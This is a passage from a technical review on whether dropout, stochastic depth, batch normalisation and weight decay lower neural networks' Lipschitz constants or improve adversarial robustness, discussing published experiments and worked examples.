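| Wei and colleagues' penalty plus noise in the updates | 72.99 |

The penalty alone does not match dropout because dropout also makes each training step noisy. Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over many dropout masks per step, which reduces the noise without changing the average objective. The results got worse, then recovered when they added noise back. This effect disappeared with a transformer on a corpus of 103 million tokens.

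The second row of the table is the most relevant to sensitivity because its penalty, which weights all classes equally, is closest to a general limit on how fast the outputs can change. That penalty did little better than weight decay, so dropout's benefit in this experiment came from the weighting by uncertainty, which a Lipschitz constant does not measure.

### Why this does not bound sensitivity to the input

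By the chain rule, a network's input Jacobian is the product of J, the Jacobian of the output with respect to a hidden layer h, and the Jacobian of h with respect to the input. Dropout on h penalises J but not the other factor. For example, suppose the only training input is x = 1, and each of two networks has a single hidden unit h, which is also its output. One computes h = ReLU(x) and the other computes h = ReLU(1000x − 999). Both give h = 1 at x = 1, so dropout on the hidden unit gives them the same loss under every mask. But the first network's output has a slope of 1 at that point, and the second's has a slope of 1,000. Having to fit more training examples would rule out some networks like this.

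Dropout on the input does penalise the input Jacobian, because the input takes the place of h. But the factor h_k² becomes the square of the pixel's value, so a pixel that is 0 in every training image adds nothing to the penalty, however sensitive the network is to it. Many pixels near the border of MNIST images are almost always 0, and an attacker can change them.

Even with dropout on every layer, a small penalty does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant, because the penalty is an average over training examples and the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all inputs. A network can also reduce the penalty by scaling up its scores to become more confident, which raises the Lipschitz constant. Finally, the Taylor expansion is accurate for small disturbances, but at p = 0.5 dropout changes each activation by as much as the activation itself.

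Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, avoided the Taylor expansion by studying squared error with dropout on only the last hidden layer, where the penalty is exact. On 1,000 MNIST images, a network with 1,000 hidden units reached 79% test accuracy without dropout and over 88% with either dropout or the explicit penalty. They found that dropout leads to flatter minima, where the loss changes little when the weights change, which is a different property from stability to changes in the input.

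They also found that dropout makes the incoming weight vectors of different hidden units line up along a few directions, which could increase the layer's operator norm. For example, if 1,000 units have incoming weight vectors of length 1, the operator norm is about 32 when the vectors all point the same way and about 3.2 when they are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions.

One theorem connects dropout to the global Lipschitz constant. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) shows that, for networks trained with p = 0.5 and under certain assumptions, the constant is with high probability at most a quantity computed from the training steps multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hidden units. The proof requires the units to take enough different on/off patterns during training, and dropout's random masks help produce them. Dropout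 therefore makes it easier to infer the constant from the training run, but the theorem does not show that dropout makes the constant smaller.

### Measured Lipschitz constants

Khromov and Singh found that the Jacobian lower bound of ResNet20, a 20-layer network with skip connections, fell as the dropout rate rose. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data at dropout rates (1 − p) of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4, with a dropout layer before each residual block and another before the last linear layer.

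They then trained without dropout, using eight strengths of weight decay from 0 to 0.0025. The Jacobian lower bound fell again, with some noise, so the drop is not specific to dropout. The experiment does not show whether dropout lowers the bound more than an equally useful amount of weight decay.

The Jacobian lower bound can also fall because the scores get smaller, which by itself leaves the certified radius unchanged. Dropout can keep the scores smaller because it makes it harder for a network to be extremely confident on its training examples. In a separate experiment, Khromov and Singh found that applying softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities, greatly shrinks the measured constant, although it never changes which class has the highest score. To show that dropout made ResNet20 more robust, they would have needed to compare margins as well.

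### Skipping whole blocks more often with depth

Stochastic depth is a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks at random during training, leaving only the skip connection. Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, raised the skipping probability with depth, aiming to limit the network's Lipschitz constant. In a network of L blocks, training skips block l with probability 1 − κ^(l/L), where κ is a target they set to 0.7. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks.

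The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD-20 (projected gradient descent) takes 20 small steps to raise the loss, and AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy reported under any part of AutoAttack.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Under PGD-20 | Under AutoAttack | Mean measured slope | Largest measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
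| No skipping | 91.00% | 30.4% | 28.5% | 0.0111 | 0.2492 |
| Skipping rises linearly to 10% | 89.27% | 26.0% | 24.1% | 0.0153 | 0.2766 |
| Nayal and colleagues' schedule | 90.88% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 0.0119 | 0.2601 |

Their schedule improved accuracy under attack by about 3 percentage points, but the measured slopes were slightly higher than without skipping, so a lower Lipschitz constant does not seem to explain the gain. The measurement is weak, though, because it compares the outputs before and after one tiny perturbation of each input, which may not be in the steepest direction.

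The theory behind the schedule also has problems. It bounds the average constant of the smaller networks sampled in training, but ordinary stochastic depth runs every block at inference. If a block has constant 2 and training skips it 30% of the time, the average constant is 0.7·2 + 0.3·1 = 1.7. The published formula swaps the two probabilities and gives 1.3, which would mean skipping a block more often raises the average. The theory also assumes every layer has a finite constant, and standard attention layers don't have one. Nayal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified a bound on the global constant.

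The accuracy under attack is surprisingly high even for the network without skipping. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports about 0% accuracy for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers under perturbations of this size, so the attacks on ViT-Tiny may have been too weak. The 3-point gain is not much evidence, both for this reason and because no figures are given for variation between runs.

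### Attacks on networks trained with dropout

The direct tests mostly find no benefit from dropout alone. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with several dropout rates and attacked them with a single gradient step. Without dropout, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 56.4% when the attack could change each pixel by 2 out of 255. The networks trained with dropout did about as well, whether or not dropout stayed on at test time.

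Khromov and Singh found that dropout lowers the Jacobian lower bound for the same kind of network on the same data set. The two studies put dropout in different places, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they suggest that a lower measured slope does not necessarily make a network harder to fool.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, also found that ordinary training with dropout did not make the network significantly more robust on MNIST, even with a dropout layer after every non-linear layer. They used a stronger, 40-step attack.

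Dropout helped when Vivek and Babu combined it with adversarial training that used single-step attacks, which takes little compute but often fails. After about 2,000 training steps, the single-step attack no longer raised the loss, so the network stopped getting useful adversarial examples. They trace this to overfitting. Dropout after every non-linear layer reduced the overfitting, and robustness to a 40-step attack peaked at a dropout rate of 0.4. Dropout only after the fully connected layers, the usual placement, was much less effective. Their final method starts with a high dropout rate, lowers it to zero during training, and uses no dropout at test time, so the gain is in the learned weights. Those weights became robust through training on adversarial examples, and dropout helped by keeping the examples useful.

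*MIMIR* (2023) reports a similar pattern for an adversarially trained CaiT-S36, a deep vision transformer. When dropout rose from 0.1 to 0.2, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 44.0% under attack and from 72.7% to 75.4% without attack. The run with more dropout also used a different learning-rate setting, so dropout may not have caused the whole difference.

The most recent direct test, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), compares network intrusion detectors trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 to detectors trained without dropout. Adversarial attacks succeeded slightly less often against some of the detectors with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

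### Keeping dropout on at test time

Some researchers proposed leaving the randomness on at test time. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) treats defence as a game between attacker and defender and chooses the test-time dropout rate accordingly. Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning, which applies a weighted form of dropout to a trained network. It keeps larger activations with higher probability and scales up the ones it keeps.

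Such defences can look strong because most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. With random masks, the attacker computes the gradient for one mask, and the network then classifies the image with another. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss with a slope that averages 1 but varies between masks with a standard deviation of 3. If the slopes are normally distributed, the gradient from a single mask has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The attack therefore often fails, although the average slope is as steep as before.

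Averaging over masks reduces the noise. The sign is wrong about 15% of the time with 10 masks and about 0.04% with 100. This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients. In a linear model, the output averaged over masks equals the output of the full network, so test-time dropout does not change the average model's Lipschitz constant.

Athalye and colleagues used this method against several defences from a 2018 conference. One was stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues had tested mostly with single-step attacks and also with an iterative one. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 10 random prunings at each of many steps, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% for changes of up to about 8 out of 255 per pixel. Seven of the nine defences they examined relied on gradients that were misleading or hard to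 use, and their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrects the 2018 result for stochastic activation pruning, because the test had left out the step of the defence that averages the output over many random prunings. With 100 prunings per image, the original attack mostly failed, even after 10,000 steps. But adversarial examples made on the network without pruning fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggests that pruning mainly made the gradients harder to use. A new attack that used the defended network's output but took gradients from the network without pruning reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

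Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of misleading gradients, such as single-step attacks working better than multi-step ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence based on random noise can show none of these signs and still appear robust because of misleading gradients.

The problem persists in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which describes SAFER, a defence that combines a network's predictions on randomly altered views of an image. SAFER gave large gains over the undefended network against adversarial examples made on another network, but only a small advantage when the attacker averaged gradients over eight random views at each step.

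## Does batch normalisation shrink a network's effective weights?

Batch normalisation shrinks the effective weights of some channels and enlarges those of others, depending on how much each channel varies over the training data and on its learned scale parameter γ. The size of the raw weights, which training stores and updates, has almost no influence on the effective weights. Weight decay on the raw weights therefore doesn't limit the effective weights directly and mainly changes the speed of training.

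### Folding the layer into the weights

Suppose a linear layer computes w·x + b for one channel, and the stored mean and variance of that channel are μ and σ². In inference mode, batch normalisation then outputs

γ·(w·x + b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β = (c·w)·x + c·(b − μ) + β, where c = γ/√(σ² + ε).

After training, a linear layer with weights w followed by batch normalisation computes the same function as a plain linear layer with weights c·w and a new constant, where c is the normalisation's fixed scale factor. The effective weights are therefore c·w. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes this folding as a routine step before a network runs on a device, because it removes the batch normalisation operations. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) simulates low-precision rounding on the folded weights, since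 the deployed network applies those.

Gouk and colleagues treat batch normalisation as a separate layer. Subtracting and adding constants does not affect how fast the output changes, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of the diagonal matrix of multipliers c. Ignoring the small ε, this is the largest |γ|/σ over all channels.

When γ = 1, batch normalisation halves the effective weights of a channel whose standard deviation over the training data is 2, and multiplies those of a channel whose standard deviation is 0.1 by ten. A batch normalisation layer with these two channels has a Lipschitz constant of 10, the larger of the two scaling factors.

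That constant does not determine how sensitive the folded layer is, as two cases with the same channel standard deviations, 2 and 0.1, show. In the first case, the two inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and each channel copies one input with a raw weight of 1. The folded weights are 0.5 and 10, so the operator norm is 10. In the second case, both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the raw weights are 2 and 0.1. The product bound is 2·10 = 20, but the true constant is 1 because the folded weights are 2·0.5 = 1 and 0.1·10 = 1, with the multiplier of 10 only offsetting the small raw weight.

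The difference between the two cases comes from the data. Let u be the direction of a unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let s be the standard deviation of u·x over the training data. The channel's standard deviation is then σ = ‖w‖·s, and the length of the effective weight vector is

|γ|·‖w‖/(‖w‖·s) = |γ|/s.

A unit gets long effective weights if it responds to a direction in which the data barely vary, and short ones if the data vary a lot. Long effective weights are a problem for stability because an attacker can change an input by much more than it usually varies in the data. In the first case above, changing the second input by 0.5 takes it five standard deviations from its mean and moves the output by 5.

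The constant ε limits the multiplier c to at most |γ|/√ε, even for a channel that never varied in training. With the common choice ε = 0.00001, this limit is about 316 times |γ|.

Extreme values change the multiplier in training mode but not in inference mode. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, point out that during training each example contributes to the standard deviation that divides it, so a huge value also raises the standard deviation. In a fully connected layer with a batch of B examples, the normalised value (before γ and β) therefore cannot exceed √(B − 1), which is about 11.3 for a batch of 128. In inference mode the stored standard deviation is fixed, so the output grows in proportion to the input without limit. Summers and Dinneen also found that real networks had a wider range of outputs at inference than in training.

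There is some evidence that the spread between channels and layers is large in practice. Gouk and colleagues plotted the Lipschitz constant of each layer of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier without skip connections, after training with various methods. They left out the version with batch normalisation because its constants varied too much, often being more than ten times as large as with other methods and sometimes ten times smaller. It is unclear whether these figures include the multipliers c, and they mean little if they are norms of the raw weights alone. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) reports that in one early layer of a trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, the weight ranges differed so much between output channels that one shared 8-bit scale could not represent them all accurately. Unequal multipliers can produce this spread,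 but so can unequal raw weights.

### Why the size of the raw weights does not matter

Multiplying all the weights into a normalised channel by the same positive number leaves its output unchanged. This property is called scale invariance, and the proof takes one line. If w and b become α·w and α·b, with α > 0, every value y in the batch becomes α·y, the mean becomes α·μ, and the standard deviation becomes α·σ. The normalised value is then

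(α·y − α·μ)/(α·σ) = (y − μ)/σ,

the same as before. Summers and Dinneen note that this is exact only if ε = 0. With a small ε it holds very nearly, unless the channel's variance is so small that ε is no longer negligible next to it.

The proof applies directly to training mode. In inference mode, the stored statistics must also match the new weights. Multiplying a finished network's weights by 100 without updating the stored standard deviation changes the output, and recomputing the statistics restores the original function. In the first case above, raw weights of 100 instead of 1 would give standard deviations of 200 and 10, multipliers of 0.005 and 0.1, and the same effective weights of 0.5 and 10.

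The norms of the raw weights therefore don't indicate how sensitive a network is to its input. Halving every raw weight in a network with 20 normalised layers divides the product of the layers' operator norms by 2²⁰, or about a million, but the network still computes the same function. A product bound that includes the multipliers stays the same, because each multiplier doubles when the weights halve.

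*Position* (2025) uses scale invariance to test measures that researchers use to predict how well a network will generalise. It proves that training with a constant learning rate and weight decay passes through exactly the same functions as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted decay. In the second run the raw weights can grow arbitrarily large, and any measure that depends on their size grows with them, while the test error stays the same. One such measure is the path norm, which is closely related to the path regulariser that describes dropout's penalty in linear networks.

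### What weight decay on the raw weights does

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, which limits what a network without normalisation can compute. With batch normalisation, the raw weights can become arbitrarily small without changing the function the network computes. Weight decay still clearly helps, however. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), it raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network with batch normalisation from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, an image data set with 100 classes.

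Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, explains how it helps. Because the loss is the same at w and at α·w, the gradient at α·w is 1/α times the gradient at w. Now write the weight vector as w = α·u, where u has length 1, so that α is the norm of w. A gradient step with learning rate η changes it to

α·u − (η/α)·∇L(u).

Dividing the update by α shows that the direction u moves as if the learning rate were η/α². The effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖². With η = 0.1, a weight vector of length 1 has an effective learning rate of 0.1, and one of length 10 has an effective learning rate of 0.001.

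Without weight decay, the effective learning rate falls by itself. The loss does not change along the direction of w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras' theorem every plain gradient step makes w longer. Weight decay counteracts this growth. Van Laarhoven modelled the late phase of training, when the gradients are mostly noise, and found that the norm settles at a value proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), where λ is the strength of the decay. Making the decay 16 times stronger then halves the norm and quadruples the effective learning rate. (The paper prints √(η/λ) for the resulting effective learning rate, but dividing η by the squared norm gives √(ηλ), which also fits the paper's experiments.)

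Those experiments used a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. Test error was roughly constant along lines of constant effective learning rate, and the best learning rate for ordinary gradient descent was inversely proportional to λ. When van Laarhoven reset every weight vector to length 1 after each step, the strength of the decay barely mattered, except at large values.

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation in two more ways. They first applied weight decay to only some of the layers. Decay on the convolutional layers, all of which had batch normalisation, produced most of the gain in accuracy. Decay on the final layer made no visible difference, even though this was the only layer without batch normalisation and so the only one where decay could limit the function directly. They then trained a network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled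 each layer's weights to match the norm of the same layer in a network with decay. This leaves the predictions unchanged and copies only the effective learning rate. The rescaling closed almost the whole accuracy gap, and adding decay on the final layer closed the rest. Without decay or rescaling, the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 passes.

*Norm matters* (2018) reached the same result on CIFAR-10 by correcting the learning rate instead of the weights. Together these experiments are strong evidence that weight decay on normalised layers works through the effective learning rate. However, they measured accuracy rather than the length of the effective weights. A higher effective learning rate leads training to different weight directions and different values of γ, and the resulting effective weights could be larger or smaller.

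Shrinking the raw weights makes the network less stable to changes in those weights. If a weight vector has length 10, a change of length 1 turns it by at most about 6 degrees, but the same change can turn a vector of length 1 by 60 degrees or more. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that multiplying the raw weights by α multiplies the curvature of the loss with respect to them by 1/α², so halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, so for every learning rate there is a weight norm below which training is unstable.

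In their experiments, stronger weight decay caused more sudden jumps in the training loss, both in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and in a transformer with 187 million parameters. Small networks trained on MNIST showed the same jumps only with batch normalisation. So weight decay, which people usually associate with stability, can make a normalised network less stable to changes in its weights without changing its sensitivity to the input.

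### Weight decay on gamma

Weight decay on γ mostly fails to limit the effective weights in a plain ReLU network, even though γ multiplies them directly, because the next normalisation layer undoes it. If all the γ and β of one layer halve, so do its effective weights and its ReLU outputs. The next layer's channels then have half the standard deviation, which doubles their multipliers and therefore that layer's effective weights. Van Laarhoven concludes that only the γ of the last normalised layer is really subject to the penalty. This argument applies to the common scale of a layer's γ values, but their relative sizes still matter because they determine how much each channel contributes to the next layer.

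Summers and Dinneen argue that decay on γ and β has a regularising effect when a path from the layer to the network's output passes through no other normalisation layer, and that skip connections create many such paths. Their results on the image data set Caltech-256 fit this argument. Decay on γ and β raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.91 percentage points but lowered that of Inception-v3, which has no skip connections, by 0.13 points.

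Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization*, worked out which γ matters in a residual block. If the residual branch ends in batch normalisation, the variance of its output equals the square of the last γ. With γ = 1 the branch adds a variance of 1 to the skip connection's output, and with γ = 0.1 it adds 0.01. Decay on the last γ therefore shrinks the branch relative to the skip connection. Decay on earlier γ values in the branch has no such effect, because the last normalisation removes their common scale.

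They then applied decay to different groups of γ in networks trained on photographs of pets. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Weight decay applied to | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights only | 82.94% | 80.99% |
| Raw weights and the last γ of each residual branch | 85.65% | 85.74% |
| Raw weights and γ on the skip path of downsampling blocks | 80.08% | 79.21% |
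| Raw weights and γ of the first layer | 82.40% | 82.37% |
| Raw weights and all other γ | 83.51% | 82.91% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in the last row to a higher effective learning rate for γ, since the common scale of these γ values cancels just as the scale of raw weights does. The results concern accuracy, and neither their paper nor Summers and Dinneen's shows that decay on γ lowers a network's Lipschitz constant.

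These details also make published comparisons harder to interpret. According to Kim and colleagues, PyTorch's default weight decay covers every trainable parameter, including γ and β. In TensorFlow, people usually apply the penalty only to the raw weights. Two papers can therefore report the same weight decay although only one applied it to γ. Weight decay also sets no upper limit on |γ|/σ, so networks with guaranteed bounds constrain that ratio explicitly.

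### Dropout in front of batch normalisation

Dropout changes the effective weights in another way if a batch normalisation layer comes after it. Dropout raises the variance during training, and batch normalisation stores this raised variance and uses it at inference, when dropout is off.

Take an activation x that has mean 0 and variance v over the data, and apply dropout in the modern form with keep probability p. During training the mean is still 0, and the variance is

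p·(v/p²) = v/p.

With a dropout keep probability of p, batch normalisation stores a variance of v/p during training, but the activation has variance v at inference. Dividing by √(v/p) therefore gives a signal with a standard deviation of √p instead of 1, which is 0.71 at p = 0.5. Classical dropout gives the same factor.

The effect is stronger if the mean m is not zero, which is usual for dropout after a ReLU because ReLU outputs are never negative. The training variance is then (m² + v)/p − m². With a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and p = 0.5, the training variance is 3, and the standard deviation at inference is 0.58 instead of 1.

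The factor of 0.71 makes the effective weights smaller than they would be if batch normalisation had stored the inference variance. This does not show that the network is less sensitive, because training can offset the factor by learning a larger γ or larger weights in later layers. The harm arises because the later layers adapted to signals with a standard deviation of 1 but receive weaker ones at inference, and their own stored variances are also wrong.

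Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, measured the damage from combining dropout with batch normalisation in four image classifiers. In each block, they put dropout with p = 0.5 either directly before the last batch normalisation layer or before the last convolution. To try to repair the damage, they passed the training images through the trained network in inference mode and recomputed the stored means and variances, without changing any weights. The table gives the CIFAR-100 error rates, averaged over five runs.

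| Network | No dropout | Dropout before batch normalisation | Same, statistics recomputed | Dropout before convolution | Same, statistics recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% | 25.50% | 25.20% |
| ResNeXt | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% | 19.33% | 19.09% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% | 19.48% | 19.15% |
| DenseNet | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% | 25.00% | 23.92% |

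For PreResNet with dropout directly before batch normalisation, recomputing the statistics recovered 5.9 of the 8.7 percentage points of accuracy lost to dropout. For DenseNet it recovered 4.5 of 8.9, and for Wide ResNet only 0.4 of 1.9. The variance shift therefore caused only part of the loss, and some of the rest may come from too much dropout. Recomputing the statistics also increases the multipliers of the layers that follow dropout, so here larger effective weights made the networks more accurate.

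A convolution between dropout and batch normalisation weakens the shift, especially in wide networks. Each output of the convolution is a weighted sum over many channels, so the independent dropout noise in different channels partly averages out, while the signal that the channels share adds up. Li and colleagues' formula depends on the number of channels d through d·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between a weight vector and the vector of all ones. On CIFAR-10, they measured an average d·cos²θ of 52.7 in Wide ResNet and 2.9 in PreResNet. For channels with mean 0 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the formula then gives a standard deviation at inference of 0.93 times the training value in Wide ResNet and 0.74 times in PreResNet.

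The simplest way to avoid the shift is to use dropout only after the last batch normalisation layer. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 0.2 in that position lowered the error of a 200-layer residual network from 21.70% to 21.48%. They also tried replacing dropout with milder noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number between 1 − b and 1 + b. With this noise, the ratio of inference variance to training variance is 3/(3 + b²) for zero-mean activations, or 0.997 at b = 0.1, compared with 0.9 for ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1.

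The same kind of mismatch affects layer normalisation, which most transformers use, but in the opposite direction. Layer normalisation computes the standard deviation from each input's activations, so at inference it divides by the smaller, noise-free value and its outputs are too large. Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models*, found this in a model trained with 10% dropout to predict antibody structures. Its first predicted movements were 5.6% too long on average, close to the 5.4% that the factor 1/√0.9 implies. Scaling the normalised outputs down to match reduced the model's error by 13.3% without retraining. They derive an equivalent correction for batch normalisation but do not test it.

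## Does batch normalisation lower or raise the Lipschitz constant?

Batch normalisation can lower the Lipschitz constant by shrinking signals that vary a lot over the training data, or raise it by enlarging signals that barely vary. The best-known evidence that it lowers the constant is about how the training loss responds to changes in activations and weights, and we can infer little from it about how the output responds to a changed input.

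### The loss during training

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by stopping the distribution of each layer's inputs from shifting. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after the batch normalisation layers, with a mean and variance that changed at every training step. The noise made the distributions of the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the network trained almost as well as one with batch normalisation and no added noise. The same noise kept a network without batch normalisation from training at all. They concluded that batch normalisation helps because it makes the loss smoother.

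Their main theorem compares a network with and without one batch normalisation layer. Take one unit of a fully connected layer and a batch of m examples. The unit produces m outputs, with standard deviation σ. Let g be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to these outputs. Now insert a batch normalisation layer after the unit, leave every weight as it was, and call the new list of derivatives G. The theorem states that

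‖G‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)·(‖g‖² − (1/m)·(Σ_b g_b)² − (1/m)·(Σ_b g_b·ŷ_b)²),

where ŷ_b is the normalised output for example b, before γ and β.

The factor γ²/σ² is the square of the layer's multiplier. The first subtracted term comes from the part of g that would shift all m outputs by the same amount. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, so a common shift no longer affects the loss. The second subtracted term comes from the part that would stretch the outputs away from their mean, and dividing by σ cancels the stretch.

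For example, suppose a batch of four has normalised outputs (1, 1, −1, −1) and derivatives g = (3, 1, 1, −1). Then ‖g‖² = 12 and each subtracted term is 4, leaving 4. With γ = σ, the length of the gradient falls from about 3.5 to 2. With γ = 3σ, the right-hand side is 36, so the gradient can be longer than before.

Both subtractions occur only in training mode, where the batch's mean and standard deviation change with its values. In inference mode these statistics are fixed, so both terms disappear and only γ²/σ² remains, which can be above or below 1.

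The proof also assumes that the later layers have the same gradient in both networks. This holds exactly if γ = σ and β is the batch mean, because the layer then returns its original outputs, but the factor γ²/σ² is then 1. For any other γ or β, the later layers receive different inputs, so their gradient may differ. The theorem therefore gives stronger support for the subtracted terms than for the factor γ²/σ².

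A further theorem extends the bound to the layer's weights, for the worst case over input batches up to a given norm. Santurkar and colleagues also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 for 15,000 steps. At each step they moved the weights various distances along the gradient and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost 100 times as much in the network without batch normalisation. The same pattern appeared in 25-layer linear networks. Other normalisation schemes, which divide by the average absolute value or by the largest value, smoothed the loss about as well. Santurkar and colleagues left out networks with skip connections, which seem to bring several of the same benefits and would have confused the comparison.

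All of these measurements keep the images fixed, so they show stability to changes in the weights. Khromov and Singh's bound is one possible link to stability in the input. It says that the input Lipschitz constant can grow by at most the parameter Lipschitz constant times the distance the weights move. But a smoother loss allows larger training steps, so the weights may move further, and the bound need not get smaller.

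### An upper bound that shrinks with each layer

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, makes a much stronger claim, that normalisation can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of normalisation layers. The argument uses the product bound. For a plain network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K and batch normalisation after each of them,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖N₁‖·…·‖W_K‖·‖N_K‖,

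where ‖N_k‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the k-th normalisation layer. If the signals entering the layer have a large variance, the layer divides by a large number and ‖N_k‖ is small. Twenty layers that each divide by 10 would lower the bound by a factor of 10²⁰.

Than trained a 10-layer ReLU network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the variance of the signals at each layer started small, then rose far above 1 in several layers. For ResNet18, the product of the weight norms reached about 10⁵⁰, and the product of 1/σ over the 20 batch normalisation layers was about 10⁻²⁵.

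If both figures cover the same layers, the remaining bound is 10²⁵, which is too large to certify anything. Dividing an upper bound by 10²⁵ also does not show that the true constant fell, because the original bound may have been far above it.

The reduction factor also depends on how the raw weights are scaled, even when the network computes the same function. Because of scale invariance, halving the raw weights of all 20 normalised layers would divide both the 10⁵⁰ and the reduction factor by about a million and leave the overall 10²⁵ unchanged. The weights behind the 10⁵⁰ also come from a network trained with batch normalisation, where large raw weights do no harm, so they do not show how large the weights would be in a network trained without it.

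The effect of batch normalisation on the Lipschitz constant depends heavily on the comparison, as a chain of ten layers with one channel each shows. The chain has no non-linearities, every layer multiplies its input by the same weight, and the input to the chain has a standard deviation of 1 over the training data. Batch normalisation with γ = 1 after each layer brings the standard deviation back to 1.

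| Weight in each layer | Lipschitz constant without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |

Batch normalisation lowers the constant by a factor of about a thousand in the first row and raises it by about the same factor in the second. Than's argument assumes large variances, so it covers the first case. By the same formula, batch normalisation raises the bound wherever the variance is below 1, as it was in the ResNet18 early in training.

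Than's analysis also leaves out γ and β, as the paper acknowledges, and including them changes the conclusion. If γ equals a channel's standard deviation and β equals its mean, batch normalisation in inference mode returns the signal unchanged, up to the small ε. A network with batch normalisation can therefore compute the same function as any network without it, with the same Lipschitz constant, however large. Adding batch normalisation cannot guarantee a lower constant unless something also limits γ/σ.

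The Lipschitz constant of a batch normalisation layer is its largest multiplier 1/σ, but Than's first lemma uses the length of the whole vector of multipliers. If 64 channels all have a standard deviation of 2, the layer halves every signal and its constant is 0.5, while the lemma gives √64/2 = 4. Correcting this error makes the upper bound smaller, which strengthens Than's argument.

The other problem, which works against it, is that the ResNet18 figure appears to use a single σ for each layer. Suppose that 63 of a layer's 64 channels have a standard deviation of 10 and one has 0.1. The average variance is about 98, so a calculation with a single σ treats the layer as dividing every channel by about 10. But the layer multiplies the last channel by 10, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is about 100 times the value calculated from the average. ResNet18 also has skip connections, which the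 theorem does not cover.

Even in a plain network, there is a limit to how far batch normalisation can lower the product bound. Suppose a layer has n input and n output channels, γ = 1 throughout, and the inputs come from an earlier normalised layer. Each input then has variance at most 1, because a ReLU in between can only lower the variance. The variances of the n outputs add up to at most n·‖W‖², so at least one output has standard deviation at most ‖W‖. Batch normalisation multiplies that output by at least 1/‖W‖, ignoring ε. The layer's share of the product bound, ‖W‖ times the largest multiplier, is therefore at least 1.

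Batch normalisation can thus cancel a large weight norm in such a layer, but it cannot bring the layer's contribution to the bound below 1. If the weights already have norm 1, batch normalisation either leaves the bound unchanged or raises it.

### Exponential growth with well-behaved weights

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, examine networks in which every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects its input without changing the length. The activations are linear, so nothing except batch normalisation can amplify a signal. They prove that for every depth m there are orthogonal weights for which

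L ≥ C·e^(c·m),

where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on the depth. A guarantee that holds the norm of every weight matrix to 1 therefore fails once batch normalisation sits between the matrices.

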